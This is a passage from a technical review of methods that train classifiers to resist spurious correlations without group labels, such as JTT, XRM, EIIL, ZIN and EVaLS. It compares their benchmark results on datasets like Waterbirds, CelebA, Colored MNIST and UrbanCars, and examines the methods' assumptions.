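That size suits Waterbirds particularly well. If the high-loss cluster contained exactly the 240 minority images, 239 places would remain. Filling these in proportion to the sizes of the majority groups would add about 184 landbirds on land and 55 waterbirds on water, almost matching the 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The background would then carry almost no information about the label, so a model trained in the ordinary way would gain little by using it.

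Simpler selections show how much the two scores contribute. The second column of results is for the five-class Colored MNIST.

| Images kept (10% of the training set) | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.2% | 1.8% |
| Largest prediction errors | 88.1% | 52.7% |
| Random, balanced using group labels | 92.7% | 71.7% |
| Selected with the two scores | 91.9% | 83.4% |

On Waterbirds, keeping the images with the largest prediction errors achieved most of the gain. The remaining difference of 3.8 points is close to the standard deviation of 3.3 for that selection. On Colored MNIST, the separate scores made a much larger difference.

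Fazla and Hashemi also list Waterbirds results of 86.0% for JTT, 77.2% for EIIL and 88.5% for Correct-n-Contrast, all copied from earlier papers. Their own class-balanced ERM baseline is 4 points above the EIIL figure and about 18 points above the class-balanced result of Yang and colleagues, so some of the apparent advantage over the older methods may come from a stronger baseline. A comparison with their own ERM is fairer, and the selected images improved that baseline by 10.8 points.

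## Choosing settings without group labels

JTT trains both of its models without group labels, but someone still has to choose when to stop training the first model and how much weight to give its errors. Liu and colleagues chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set. When they tuned for average validation accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Two other methods that train without group labels also did much worse when tuned for average accuracy.

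| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Premise 5 is therefore false for JTT in its original form. When its settings were tuned for average accuracy, JTT did worse on both datasets than an ERM model tuned for the worst group, which scored 72.6% and 47.2%.

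Average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing settings because waterbirds on land count for only 1.2% of it under the usual weighting. Raising accuracy on them from 60% to 90% adds 0.35 points, and losing half a point on landbirds on land cancels that out. The JTT model with 86.7% worst-group accuracy had an average accuracy of 93.3%, four points below ERM, so anyone tuning for average accuracy would reject it. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically selects weaker regularisation and longer training, both of which let a network memorise minority examples.

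Pezeshki and colleagues list higher figures for JTT without group-labelled validation data, 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA. For EIIL they list 64.5% and 41.7%, compared with 78.7% and 77.8% with those labels. The size of JTT's drop differs between the two papers, but it is at least 15 points on each dataset in both.

### How small the validation set can be

Liu and colleagues also tuned JTT on random fractions of the validation sets, which have 1,199 images for Waterbirds and 19,867 for CelebA.

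| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The paper's caption says the drop at one twentieth occurs on CelebA, but the figures show it on Waterbirds. The main text matches the figures, reporting that JTT still did well with 119 Waterbirds images (a tenth) and 993 CelebA images (a twentieth).

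A twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set is about 60 images, and roughly seven of them show waterbirds on land. Classifying one of those seven differently changes the group's measured accuracy by about 14 points. A twentieth of CelebA's validation set is 993 images, but only about nine of them show blond men if the set has the same proportions as the training set. JTT still lost no accuracy on CelebA when tuned on that twentieth. Chance probably explains some of the difference between the two datasets, and may also explain why a tenth of the Waterbirds set gave a better result than a fifth.

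The evenly divided Waterbirds validation set also makes small samples look more useful than they would be in practice. About 11% of its images show waterbirds on land, but a random sample of 119 images with the training proportions would contain only one or two such images.

### Using the labels to refit the last layer

Pezeshki and colleagues object to earlier methods because group labels, if available, could be used to train the classifier directly. They argue that a small group-labelled set is enough to refit a network's last layer and get excellent worst-group accuracy. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, refits the last layer on held-out images balanced across the groups.

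Ghaznavi and colleagues list results for both methods on five datasets. DFR outperforms JTT on Waterbirds (92.9% against 86.7%), CelebA (88.3% against 81.1%) and MultiNLI (74.7% against 72.6%), and by less than one point on CivilComments and UrbanCars. DFR needs only one full training run, so the objection is strong when the validation set is large.

The best use of very few labels is less clear. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested DFR with eight images per group on eight versions of four datasets. Changes in average accuracy across groups ranged from −1.2 to +7.9 points. On a fifth dataset, with 93 images per group, it rose by 10.2 points. However, these images came from the training set, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so refitting had almost no loss to reduce. Held-out images would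 probably have helped more. JTT's result with 119 images suggests that choosing settings may need fewer labels than refitting a layer, but neither paper compares the two methods on the same small set.

### Cross-risk minimisation

Cross-risk minimisation (XRM), which Pezeshki and colleagues propose, avoids the objection by using no group labels in training or validation. It replaces the reference model with two networks, called twins.

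1. Assign each training example at random to one of the twins. Each twin trains on its own half of the data, and the other half is its held-out data.
2. At every step, compute both twins' predictions for all the examples.
3. Update each twin on its own half, with a loss that gives every class equal weight.
4. For each example, find the class that the held-out twin considers most likely. Replace the example's current label with this class with probability

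$$P(\text{flip}) = \left(p - \frac{1}{C}\right)\frac{C}{C-1}$$

where p is the probability the held-out twin gives to that class and C is the number of classes.

5. After training, compare both twins' predictions with the original labels. Put an example in one environment if either twin gets it wrong, and in the other if both are right.

With two classes, the probability of flipping a label is 2p − 1, where p is the held-out twin's confidence in its prediction. Suppose a waterbird on land belongs to the second twin's half, and the first twin predicts "landbird" with 90% confidence. The label then changes to "landbird" with probability 0.8. At 60% confidence the probability is 0.2, and at 50% it is zero. The twins start with all-zero weights in their last layer, so their first predictions give each class 50% and no labels change. If the held-out prediction already matches the label, replacing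 the label with it has no effect.

XRM repeats the draw at every step. If the first twin kept predicting "landbird" with only 60% confidence, the original label would have an 11% chance of staying unchanged for ten steps (0.8^10). A label can also change back if the held-out prediction does.

After the flip, the second twin trains on this image as a landbird on land. Minority images normally limit how confident a network becomes in the background, but flipped ones make the background a better predictor. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber" and create it deliberately, because they want the twins to misclassify every minority example. From ERM's worst-group accuracy of about 62%, they estimate that two ordinary twins would correctly classify roughly half of the minority examples, which would leave the background correlated with the label in both environments. They found that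 XRM needs both the label flips and the held-out data.

### Why held-out mistakes are more informative

When a network classifies one of its own training images correctly, it may have recognised the bird or memorised the image. It cannot have memorised an image it never trained on, so its prediction for that image must come from patterns it learned from other images. Mistakes on held-out images therefore remain after the training error reaches zero, so XRM does not need early stopping.

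Automatic feature reweighting also uses held-out predictions, but only for the fifth of the training set that it sets aside. XRM gets a held-out prediction for every training example, because only one of the twins trains on each example. Neither twin trains on the validation images, so XRM can assign them to environments in the same way.

Held-out predictions do not show why an example is hard. Pezeshki and colleagues note that CrossSplit, a method for training with noisy labels, uses a similar pair of networks and treats a confident held-out mistake as a sign that the label is wrong. XRM instead treats it as a sign of a spurious feature. In a dataset with both problems, XRM would put mislabelled majority examples and correctly labelled minority examples in the same environment.

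### Choosing settings by the number of flips

The twins also have settings to choose, including the learning rate and weight decay. Pezeshki and colleagues train XRM with ten random combinations and keep the one with the most labels flipped from their original values at the end of training. They reason that each flip marks a confident mistake on a held-out example, so more flips mean that the twins rely more on the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, almost all the flips were in the two minority groups, and combinations with more flips generally led to higher worst-group accuracy in the final model.

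This criterion can also favor a bad model. Twins that use only the background would flip the labels of the 240 minority images in the Waterbirds training set, but twins that classify every bird as a landbird would flip all 1,113 waterbird labels. Pezeshki and colleagues exclude combinations that misclassify every example of a class, and the equal class weights make such combinations less likely. But the exclusion would not catch twins that misclassify 90% of the waterbirds, which would still flip about 1,000 labels.

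Checking whether flips predict worst-group accuracy also requires group labels, so a user whose new dataset lacks them cannot repeat the check. Waterbirds was a fairly easy case because XRM worked well on it over a wide range of learning rates and weight decays.

Pezeshki and colleagues choose the settings for the second training run by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, with groups defined by class label and inferred environment. They use the human group labels only to measure the final test accuracy.

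### How XRM compares with human labels

The table gives worst-group accuracy for GroupDRO, averaged over ten runs. In the first column of results, the classes are the groups in both training and validation.

| Dataset | Class labels only | Human group labels | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
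| Average of these four | 67.7% | 80.5% | 80.4% |
| ImageNet backgrounds | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

(The paper's text gives the average with human labels as 80.6%, but its tables give 80.5%.)

On the first four datasets, GroupDRO worked about as well with XRM's environments as with human labels. On Waterbirds, XRM also did better without early stopping than earlier methods did at their best stopping time. XRM did not improve results on the ImageNet backgrounds, but neither did human labels, so we cannot tell from that dataset whether XRM found good environments.

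XRM did less well with training methods other than GroupDRO. When Pezeshki and colleagues reweighted the groups on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 82.0% with XRM and 87.3% with human labels. When they discarded examples until the groups were equal in size, the figures were 77.7% and 87.1%. On CivilComments, discarding examples gave 44.6% with XRM and 71.1% with human labels. GroupDRO may be less sensitive to errors in the inferred groups because it adjusts each group's weight during training, whereas the other two methods set the balance in advance from the groups' sizes.

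Another method, BAM, also does nearly as well as XRM in this setting. It gives each training example an extra variable to absorb what the network learns quickly. The paper's table lists BAM's average over the four datasets as 79.8%, 0.6 points below XRM's, but its text describes JTT, which averages 58.9%, as the second-best method without group labels.

Pezeshki and colleagues ran a different kind of test on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained on three of the styles at a time and tested on the fourth. Worst-style accuracy was 72.6% with ERM. CORAL, a method that trains on environments, reached 77.7% with the true styles as environments, 77.3% with XRM's environments and 71.6% with random ones. XRM's environments overlapped somewhat with the styles for houses but not at all for dogs. Inferred environments can therefore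 be useful even when they do not match the human-defined ones, so they are hard to check by inspection.

### Inferred environments for model selection

XRM uses its inferred environments for both training and validation, so its results do not show how well the environments work for choosing settings alone. Ghaznavi and colleagues use inferred environments only for validation in a method called EVaLS. They start with an ordinary ERM network and divide the validation set in two. They retrain the network's last layer on the k highest-loss and k lowest-loss examples of each class in one half. They use EIIL to infer two environments in the other half, then divide each environment by label. They choose k and the other settings by accuracy on the worst-performing of the resulting parts.

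A second version is the same except that it uses human group labels to choose the settings. The table shows worst-group accuracy and standard deviation over three runs.

| Dataset | Settings chosen with inferred environments | Settings chosen with human group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.4% ± 3.1 | 89.4% ± 0.3 |
| CelebA | 85.3% ± 0.4 | 84.6% ± 1.6 |
| UrbanCars | 82.1% ± 0.9 | 83.5% ± 1.7 |

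Replacing the human labels lowered scores by at most 1.4 points, but it made the Waterbirds results much less consistent. The inferred environments were far from a clean split. The minority share of a class differed between the two by an average of 28.7 percentage points, compared with 100 for a perfect split.

A rough split can be enough, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose model A is right on 95% of majority examples and 60% of minority ones, and model B is right on 90% of both. If a share s of an environment is minority examples, A's accuracy there is 95 − 35s percent, which is below 90% when s is greater than 1/7. One environment with at least 15% minority examples is therefore enough to select B. Without any split, A would be selected on a class with 5% minority examples, because it would score 93.25% to B's 90%.

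The same calculation weakens the Waterbirds result as evidence for the inferred environments. Half of each class in that validation set consists of minority images, so B would score higher even on whole-class accuracy. CelebA is a better test because only about 6% of the blond people in its training set are men, and the validation set is probably similar.

Ghaznavi and colleagues also tried a simpler split without an environment search. They put a linear layer with random weights on the trained network's features and divided each class by whether this random classifier labeled each image correctly. They report that this works to some extent in several cases. The trained features contain information about the background, so images with similar backgrounds will tend to get similar outputs from the random layer. The calculation suggests that a modest difference in minority share may be enough.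 But the layer could equally divide the images by something unrelated to the spurious feature.

EIIL failed to produce environments with clearly different minority shares on the language datasets. The shares differed by only 0.8 percentage points in the smaller class of CivilComments, and by 1.1 and 1.9 points in two classes of MultiNLI. Ghaznavi and colleagues attribute this to the kind of imbalance in these datasets, where an attribute is rare but does not predict the label. Such an attribute has little effect on the network's outputs, which are all that EIIL uses. They therefore limit EVaLS to datasets with spurious correlations.

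Human labels can also lead to the wrong choice of settings when they cover only one of two spurious features. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset in which both the colour and the style of an added image were correlated with the class, and treated only style as known. With groups defined by class, colour and style together, EVaLS had higher worst-group accuracy than the version that used the style labels to choose settings.

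### A measure based on the model's own groups

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* uses the final model to sort validation images into groups. After one to three epochs, its method divides each class into an easy part, which the network classifies correctly, and a hard part, which it misclassifies. It then trains the network to predict both the class and the part. Each validation image goes into the group that the network predicts for it. The method uses the lowest class accuracy in any group to choose settings and to decide when to stop and whether to divide the parts again.

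The paper reports the rank correlation between the measure and the true worst-group accuracy as training progresses, where 1 would mean that both give the same ordering of the stages of training. The correlation was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on a five-class Colored MNIST, 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.71 on a skin-lesion dataset. It was only 0.43 on a digit task in which one digit is rare and ERM already has a worst-group accuracy of 93.9%. The measure is least reliable where the early errors are least related to the minority group.

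With settings chosen this way, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, both higher than JTT's results with group-labelled validation data. The correlations support choosing settings less strongly than they support deciding when to stop training, because they compare stages of the same training runs. Different settings can produce different groups, so a model might score well because its groups happen to be easy. XRM avoids this problem by fixing the validation groups before the second training run.

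### Two validation examples per group

Even correct group labels are of little use if the validation set has too few minority examples. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested this with 800 training and 200 validation images per dataset, including eight training and two validation images from each minority group. It tested GroupDRO, DFR and several methods that use explanations of a network's decisions, among others, but not JTT, EIIL or XRM. For all but one of the tested methods, the researchers chose settings by average accuracy across the four groups.

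If a group has only two images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 50% on the group has a 25% chance of classifying both images correctly, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% has a 19% chance of misclassifying at least one. If 20 settings all produced models with a true accuracy of 50%, and their results were independent, at least one would almost certainly score 100%.

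The study found errors of this kind with a method that removes the spurious feature from a chosen layer of the network. On one version of the blond-hair task, validation accuracy was highest for layer 1, but test accuracy was highest for layer 6.

Wrong group labels made model selection worse. In a task to recognise smiling faces, one method's average accuracy across the groups was 68.7% with true labels and 57.0% with labels from the automatic tool SpRAy. With SpRAy's labels, the method still produced a model about as good as the one from true labels, but that model ranked only twelfth by validation accuracy. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, selection with SpRAy's labels was essentially arbitrary.

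Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which did best overall, needs no group labels. It edits images until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then checks whether the class has really changed. The researchers chose its stopping time by how often the teacher agreed with the network. It had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine tests, but the teacher in these tests was a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. In practice, a human expert would have to judge the edited images.

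Error splitting has no comparable source of new examples. At best, XRM or EIIL could correctly label the two minority images in such a validation set, and the choice of settings would still depend on those two images.

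## Cases where the early feature should not be discarded

Error splitting removes reliance on whichever feature the reference model uses. Suppose the task is to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. The reference model will probably learn colour first, which is a sensible feature to use. Its mistakes would then be unusual cases, such as ripe tomatoes of a green variety. Treating them as a group of equal importance would train the second model to rely less on colour. Error splitting is therefore appropriate only if the early feature is spurious (premise 6).

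### Four versions of Colored MNIST

Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on four versions of Colored MNIST, using it to supply the environments for GroupDRO. In each version, one feature predicts the label equally well in every environment. A second feature is more reliable in one training environment than in the other, and matches the label only 10% of the time in testing. The table gives each feature's reliability in the pooled training data, followed by test accuracy.

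| Feature to keep | Shape matches label | Colour matches label | ERM | XRM | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (original version) | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |

The two versions with 75% for shape and 85% for colour have identical pooled training data, and so do the two with 85% for shape and 75% for colour. In each pair, the feature to keep is shape in one version and colour in the other. XRM does better than ERM when it is shape and worse when it is colour, so someone who has only the pooled images and labels cannot know which method to use.

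The table probably understates what XRM loses. If a method receives only pooled images and labels, it should produce the same classifier for both versions in a pair, apart from random variation. Suppose that this classifier follows shape and colour when they agree, and follows shape on a share u of the digits where they conflict. For the pair in which colour is the better predictor, its test accuracy is

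$$0.10 + 0.65u \ \text{ if shape is the feature to keep} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.85 - 0.75u \ \text{ if colour is}$$

The two accuracies can add up to at most 95%. XRM's total 128% and ERM's total 122%, so the runs must have differed in more than the test set, perhaps in their settings. A classifier that scores 71% on the shape version has a u of about 0.94 and would score about 15% on the colour version, not XRM's 57%.

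Lin and colleagues had already tested several methods on the same pair, and their results fit the calculation.

| Method | Shape is the feature to keep | Colour is the feature to keep |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL, then IRM | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

For the three methods without environment labels, the two accuracies sum to between 85% and about 95%. IRM does well on both versions because the true environments show which feature's reliability changes.

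### The impossibility result

Lin and colleagues proved that the same problem arises well beyond Colored MNIST. They define the invariant features as the direct causes of the label, so the label is a function of these features and independent noise. The input contains both invariant and spurious features, and the training set pools several environments without recording which environment each example came from. Theorem 1 shows that for any such dataset, the same distribution of inputs and labels could have come from a different process in which at least one of the spurious features is invariant.

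The argument uses the fact that one can factor a joint distribution in more than one order. Writing v for a single invariant feature and s for the spurious one,

$$P(v)\,P(y \mid v)\,P(s \mid v, y) = P(s)\,P(y \mid s)\,P(v \mid s, y)$$

The left side describes the original process, in which v causes the label. The proof builds a second process from the right side.

1. Draw s from its distribution in the pooled data.
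2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and use it to pick a label from the distribution of labels given s. This makes s a cause of the label.
3. Generate v from s and the label in the same way.

Both processes produce the same data, but s is the invariant feature in the second. If there are several invariant features, the proof swaps only one of them.

The theorem shows that a second process exists, but not that it is plausible. In the second process for Waterbirds, the background would determine whether a bird counts as a waterbird. Anyone who knows what "waterbird" means would reject this, but that knowledge comes from outside the training set.

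### What extra information can do

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses an additional variable Z, such as the time or place at which someone recorded each example. It learns a function ρ that assigns examples to K environments using Z alone, while it trains the classifier:

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi) - R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

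Here Φ extracts the features, ω is the shared classifier, R is the average loss, and R_k is environment k's contribution to it. Each ω_k is a classifier fitted to environment k. If ω_k does better than ω in that environment, the features relate to the label differently there, and the penalty is positive.

The guarantee depends on two conditions. Writing H(Y | A) for the lowest log loss one can achieve when predicting the label from A, they are

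$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho, \text{ for each spurious feature } X_s$$

The first condition is that Z does not help predict the label once the invariant features X_v are known. The second is that Z is informative enough to expose each spurious feature. Under these conditions and some technical assumptions, ZIN selects exactly the invariant features. Lin and colleagues also prove that it can select the wrong features if either condition fails.

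Their Corollary 1 applies to error splitting. The first condition fails if the assignment to environments can depend on the label, or can treat each example individually as EIIL does. This removes the guarantee, but not every such split is harmful. On the original Colored MNIST, for example, a colour-based error split leaves shape equally reliable in both parts.

In practice, ZIN's accuracy depends heavily on the quality of Z. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise smiling in CelebA photographs, with gender as the spurious feature. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% for ERM and 50.5% for EIIL. ZIN reached 47.6% with one extra attribute as Z, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% with environments based on gender. When identifying land cover from satellite data, ZIN reached 66.1% with location as Z but only 62.5% with climate variables, which themselves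 help predict land cover. EIIL reached 64.8% without either. Choosing Z therefore requires some knowledge of what causes the label.

### The case for suspecting easy features

Pezeshki and colleagues accept the impossibility result. They recommend XRM when the model should ignore the feature it learns fastest, because that feature is often a shortcut and more complex patterns are more likely to hold elsewhere. Lin and colleagues do not dispute that such an assumption can help, but they note that it may not hold and ask researchers to state it openly.

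The assumption helps where it holds. In the main XRM experiments, GroupDRO had a worst-group accuracy of 10.1% on Colored MNIST with the supplied environments and 69.7% with XRM's. The two papers leave open how often the easy feature is the wrong one in ordinary data. The usual benchmarks can't measure this, because researchers chose or built them to contain an easy spurious feature. Qiu and colleagues find that the spurious features in these benchmarks are much simpler than the core features, and point out that a correlated feature can be benign.

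A person can sometimes look at the split and tell whether the early feature should be discarded. Pezeshki and colleagues ran XRM on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with no environment labels. The planes that the twins classified correctly were mostly in blue skies and the deer were mostly on green landscapes, while the misclassified ones were less typical. A person knows that a plane need not have a blue sky behind it. A pattern in medical scans or census records would be harder to judge, and the person judging it would again supply information that the training set lacks.

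### When the core feature comes first

Creager and colleagues found that EIIL failed on Colored MNIST when they flipped fewer than 10% of the labels, because the ERM reference model had learned shape, which is the right feature. Colour matches the label for 85% of the training digits, so shape is the better predictor when fewer than 15% of the labels are flipped. When they flipped between 10% and 20%, EIIL did better than ERM but worse than IRM with the supplied environments.

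The way the data is split can explain why the failure is so bad. With 5% noise, a reference model that uses only shape misclassifies exactly the digits with flipped labels, so the error set contains 5% of the data and shape contradicts every label in it. Colour matches the label for 85% of the digits in both the error set and the rest of the data, because Colored MNIST assigns colours after flipping the labels. Colour therefore satisfies the invariance constraint and shape violates it. A second model that obeys the constraint would keep colour and score about 10% in testing, whereas ERM could score up to 95%.

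Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation. Each example had one core and one spurious feature, and the spurious feature was more reliable in the first half of the period than in the second. The table gives accuracy in the worst of four test environments, ordered by how much more reliable the spurious feature was than the core feature on average.

| Core feature's reliability | Spurious feature's average reliability | ERM | EIIL |
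|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% |
| 80% | 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% |
| 90% | 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% |
| 80% | 90% | 15.1% | 56.4% |
| 80% | 95% | 7.6% | 59.4% |

EIIL improved as the spurious feature became relatively more reliable, while ERM got worse. EIIL did much worse than ERM only when the core feature was the better predictor. Even at its best, EIIL was less than ten points above random guessing, while ZIN reached 64.7% to 85.4% with time as the extra variable.

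These experiments vary how reliable the features are, but a network can also learn the less reliable feature first if it is simpler. This may be why XRM did well on the version of Colored MNIST where shape was both the feature to keep and the better predictor. XRM's twin networks train on flipped labels that strengthen their reliance on colour, whereas EIIL uses whatever ERM has learned. This comparison is uncertain because of the difficulty with the XRM results within each pair.

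Creager and colleagues suggest a check that could catch an unsuitable reference model. It requires validation data from outside the training distribution that contain the sort of change expected in use. One can then look for a reference model whose accuracy drops sharply between training and validation. A model that had learned shape would show little drop, which would be a warning not to split the data by its errors.

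### Core features that a network learns in steps

Error splitting fails even if the network learns only part of the core feature alongside the spurious one. Qiu and colleagues showed this with staircase functions, where a network first learns the short terms of both the core and spurious staircases.

In their hard version, the core staircase has degree 14, the spurious one has degree 10, and the two agree on 90% of the examples. Using their formula for the weight of each term, the correlation with the label is about 0.20 for the first entry of the core staircase and 0.18 for the first entry of the spurious one. A network therefore gets about as much signal from one staircase as from the other at the start of training. In a parity function, by contrast, no single entry predicts the label, so the difference in degree produces a clear order in which the features are learned.

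Qiu and colleagues trained on 60,000 staircase examples and used JTT, SPARE and other methods to infer the minority group at every epoch. They scored each inferred group A against the true minority B with the Jaccard score, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is 1 for a perfect match. No inferred group reached 0.5. They then trained a second model with extra weight on the best group found at any epoch. Its worst-group accuracy was 42%, no better than with ordinary training, and a poor choice of stopping time cannot explain this result.

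The same problem occurred with images that combined a cat or dog with a truck or car. The vehicle was the spurious feature and matched the label 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy after the second training run was 53%. The table gives the core correlation, which measures how well the predictions match the core feature.

| Training | Hard staircase | Cats and dogs with vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Data without the spurious correlation | 0.76 | 0.70 |
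| Ordinary training on the correlated data | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Best result from the debiasing methods | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Last layer refitted on balanced data | 0.62 | 0.55 |

All the debiasing methods in this comparison left the model worse at using the core feature than ordinary training did. Refitting the last layer helped, so the network had learned more of the core feature than it was using.

The accuracy results are stronger evidence than the Jaccard scores. JTT's error set on Waterbirds, as reconstructed from the published figures, has 257 images and includes 117 of the 240 minority images, which gives a Jaccard score of only 0.31. JTT still raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points. An error set with a low score can be useful if the extra weight on its images happens to balance the data.

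Staircase functions are artificial, but Qiu and colleagues argue that they resemble real data more than parities do, because learning the simple parts of a feature helps a model learn the rest. A bird's colour or outline could be one of these simple parts. If so, the set of early errors would leave out minority images whose birds are easy to recognise and include majority images whose birds are unusual.

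### More than one spurious feature

A dataset can also contain several spurious features, and the reference model may rely mainly on one of them. UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object correlate with the label, is now a common test of this. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) describes it as much more challenging than CelebA, because a model has to avoid relying on either feature to score well on the worst group.

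The group sizes show why an error split has trouble here. According to *GRIT* (2025), each label has the following training images.

| Background | Object | Images per label |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the label | Matches the label | 3,610 |
| Misleading | Matches the label | 190 |
| Matches the label | Misleading | 190 |
| Misleading | Misleading | 10 |

If the reference model uses only the background, its error set contains 200 images per label. The object matches the label in 190 of them (95%) and in 3,610 of the 3,800 images outside the error set (also 95%). The split is therefore unrelated to whether the object matches the label. Giving each error 19 times the weight of the other images would make the background useless as a predictor and leave the object as reliable as before, so the second model would be more likely to rely on the object.

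Yang and colleagues' results for EIIL and JTT fit this calculation, because training the reference model for a second epoch made the final model rely less on the object but more on the background. *Peel, Don't Whack* reports that ERM's accuracy fell by 8.3 points when the background was misleading and by 10.1 points when the object was. Each EIIL model thus relied less than ERM on one cue and more on the other. Yang and colleagues call this "whack-a-mole" behaviour, a term from Li and colleagues, who introduced UrbanCars in 2023.

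SPARE appeared to avoid the problem, but *Peel, Don't Whack* reran SPARE and EIIL with three random seeds and got much weaker results. The table compares how far accuracy falls when both cues are misleading.

| Method | Yang and colleagues | *Peel, Don't Whack* |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.2 points | 61.4 points |
| JTT | 40.1 points | – |
| EIIL | 44.9 points | 55.9 points |
| SPARE | 8.9 points | 45.4 or 59.1 points |

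(The ERM figure for Yang and colleagues is the difference between the average and worst-group accuracies they list. The two EIIL and JTT figures from their paper are for one epoch.)

SPARE's drop was 45.4 points with the optimiser settings from its own paper and 59.1 points with the settings used for the other methods. The original SPARE figures are also hard to reconcile. Yang and colleagues list an average accuracy of 96.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 76.9%, which gives a drop of 19.7 points by their stated formula, instead of 8.9. SPARE's advantage with two spurious features is therefore much less certain than the original results suggest.

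The new runs also measured reliance on each cue directly, by swapping only the background or only the object and counting how often the prediction changed. ERM's prediction changed for 22.9% of background swaps and 18.0% of object swaps, and EIIL's changed for 21.2% and 17.2%. In these runs, EIIL barely reduced reliance on either cue, so it did not exchange one shortcut for the other.

Correct group labels do not fully solve the problem. In the results that Yang and colleagues list, GroupDRO with true labels had a worst-group accuracy of 75.2%. Refitting the last layer on balanced training images gave only 44.5%, probably because the smallest group has ten images per label. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that reweighting scales badly because every additional spurious feature divides the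 data into smaller groups. With a third independent cue that matched the label 95% of the time, the expected number of images in which all three cues were misleading would be only half an image per label. The paper's method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, adds edited images to the training set, so it can enlarge small groups instead of only reusing their existing images, as reweighting does.

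*GRIT* directly specifies what the model should ignore by training on pairs of images that differ only in the background or only in the object. With equal numbers of each kind, the object pairs account for only about 21% of the total difference in the model's features, so this smaller cue can receive too little correction.

In the new UrbanCars runs, the paper's own method, Peel, had the highest worst-group accuracy, at 94.1%, compared with 20.0% for ERM. Peel used no group labels, but the tested version is called "Peel (hand list)", which suggests that someone listed the suspect cues by hand. ShortcutProbe, which uses validation images with class labels, came second with 88.5%. The standard UrbanCars validation set has 125 images in each of the eight groups, so neither the background nor the object predicts the label there. If ShortcutProbe used that set, it had access to data without either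 correlation, even though the groups were not labelled.
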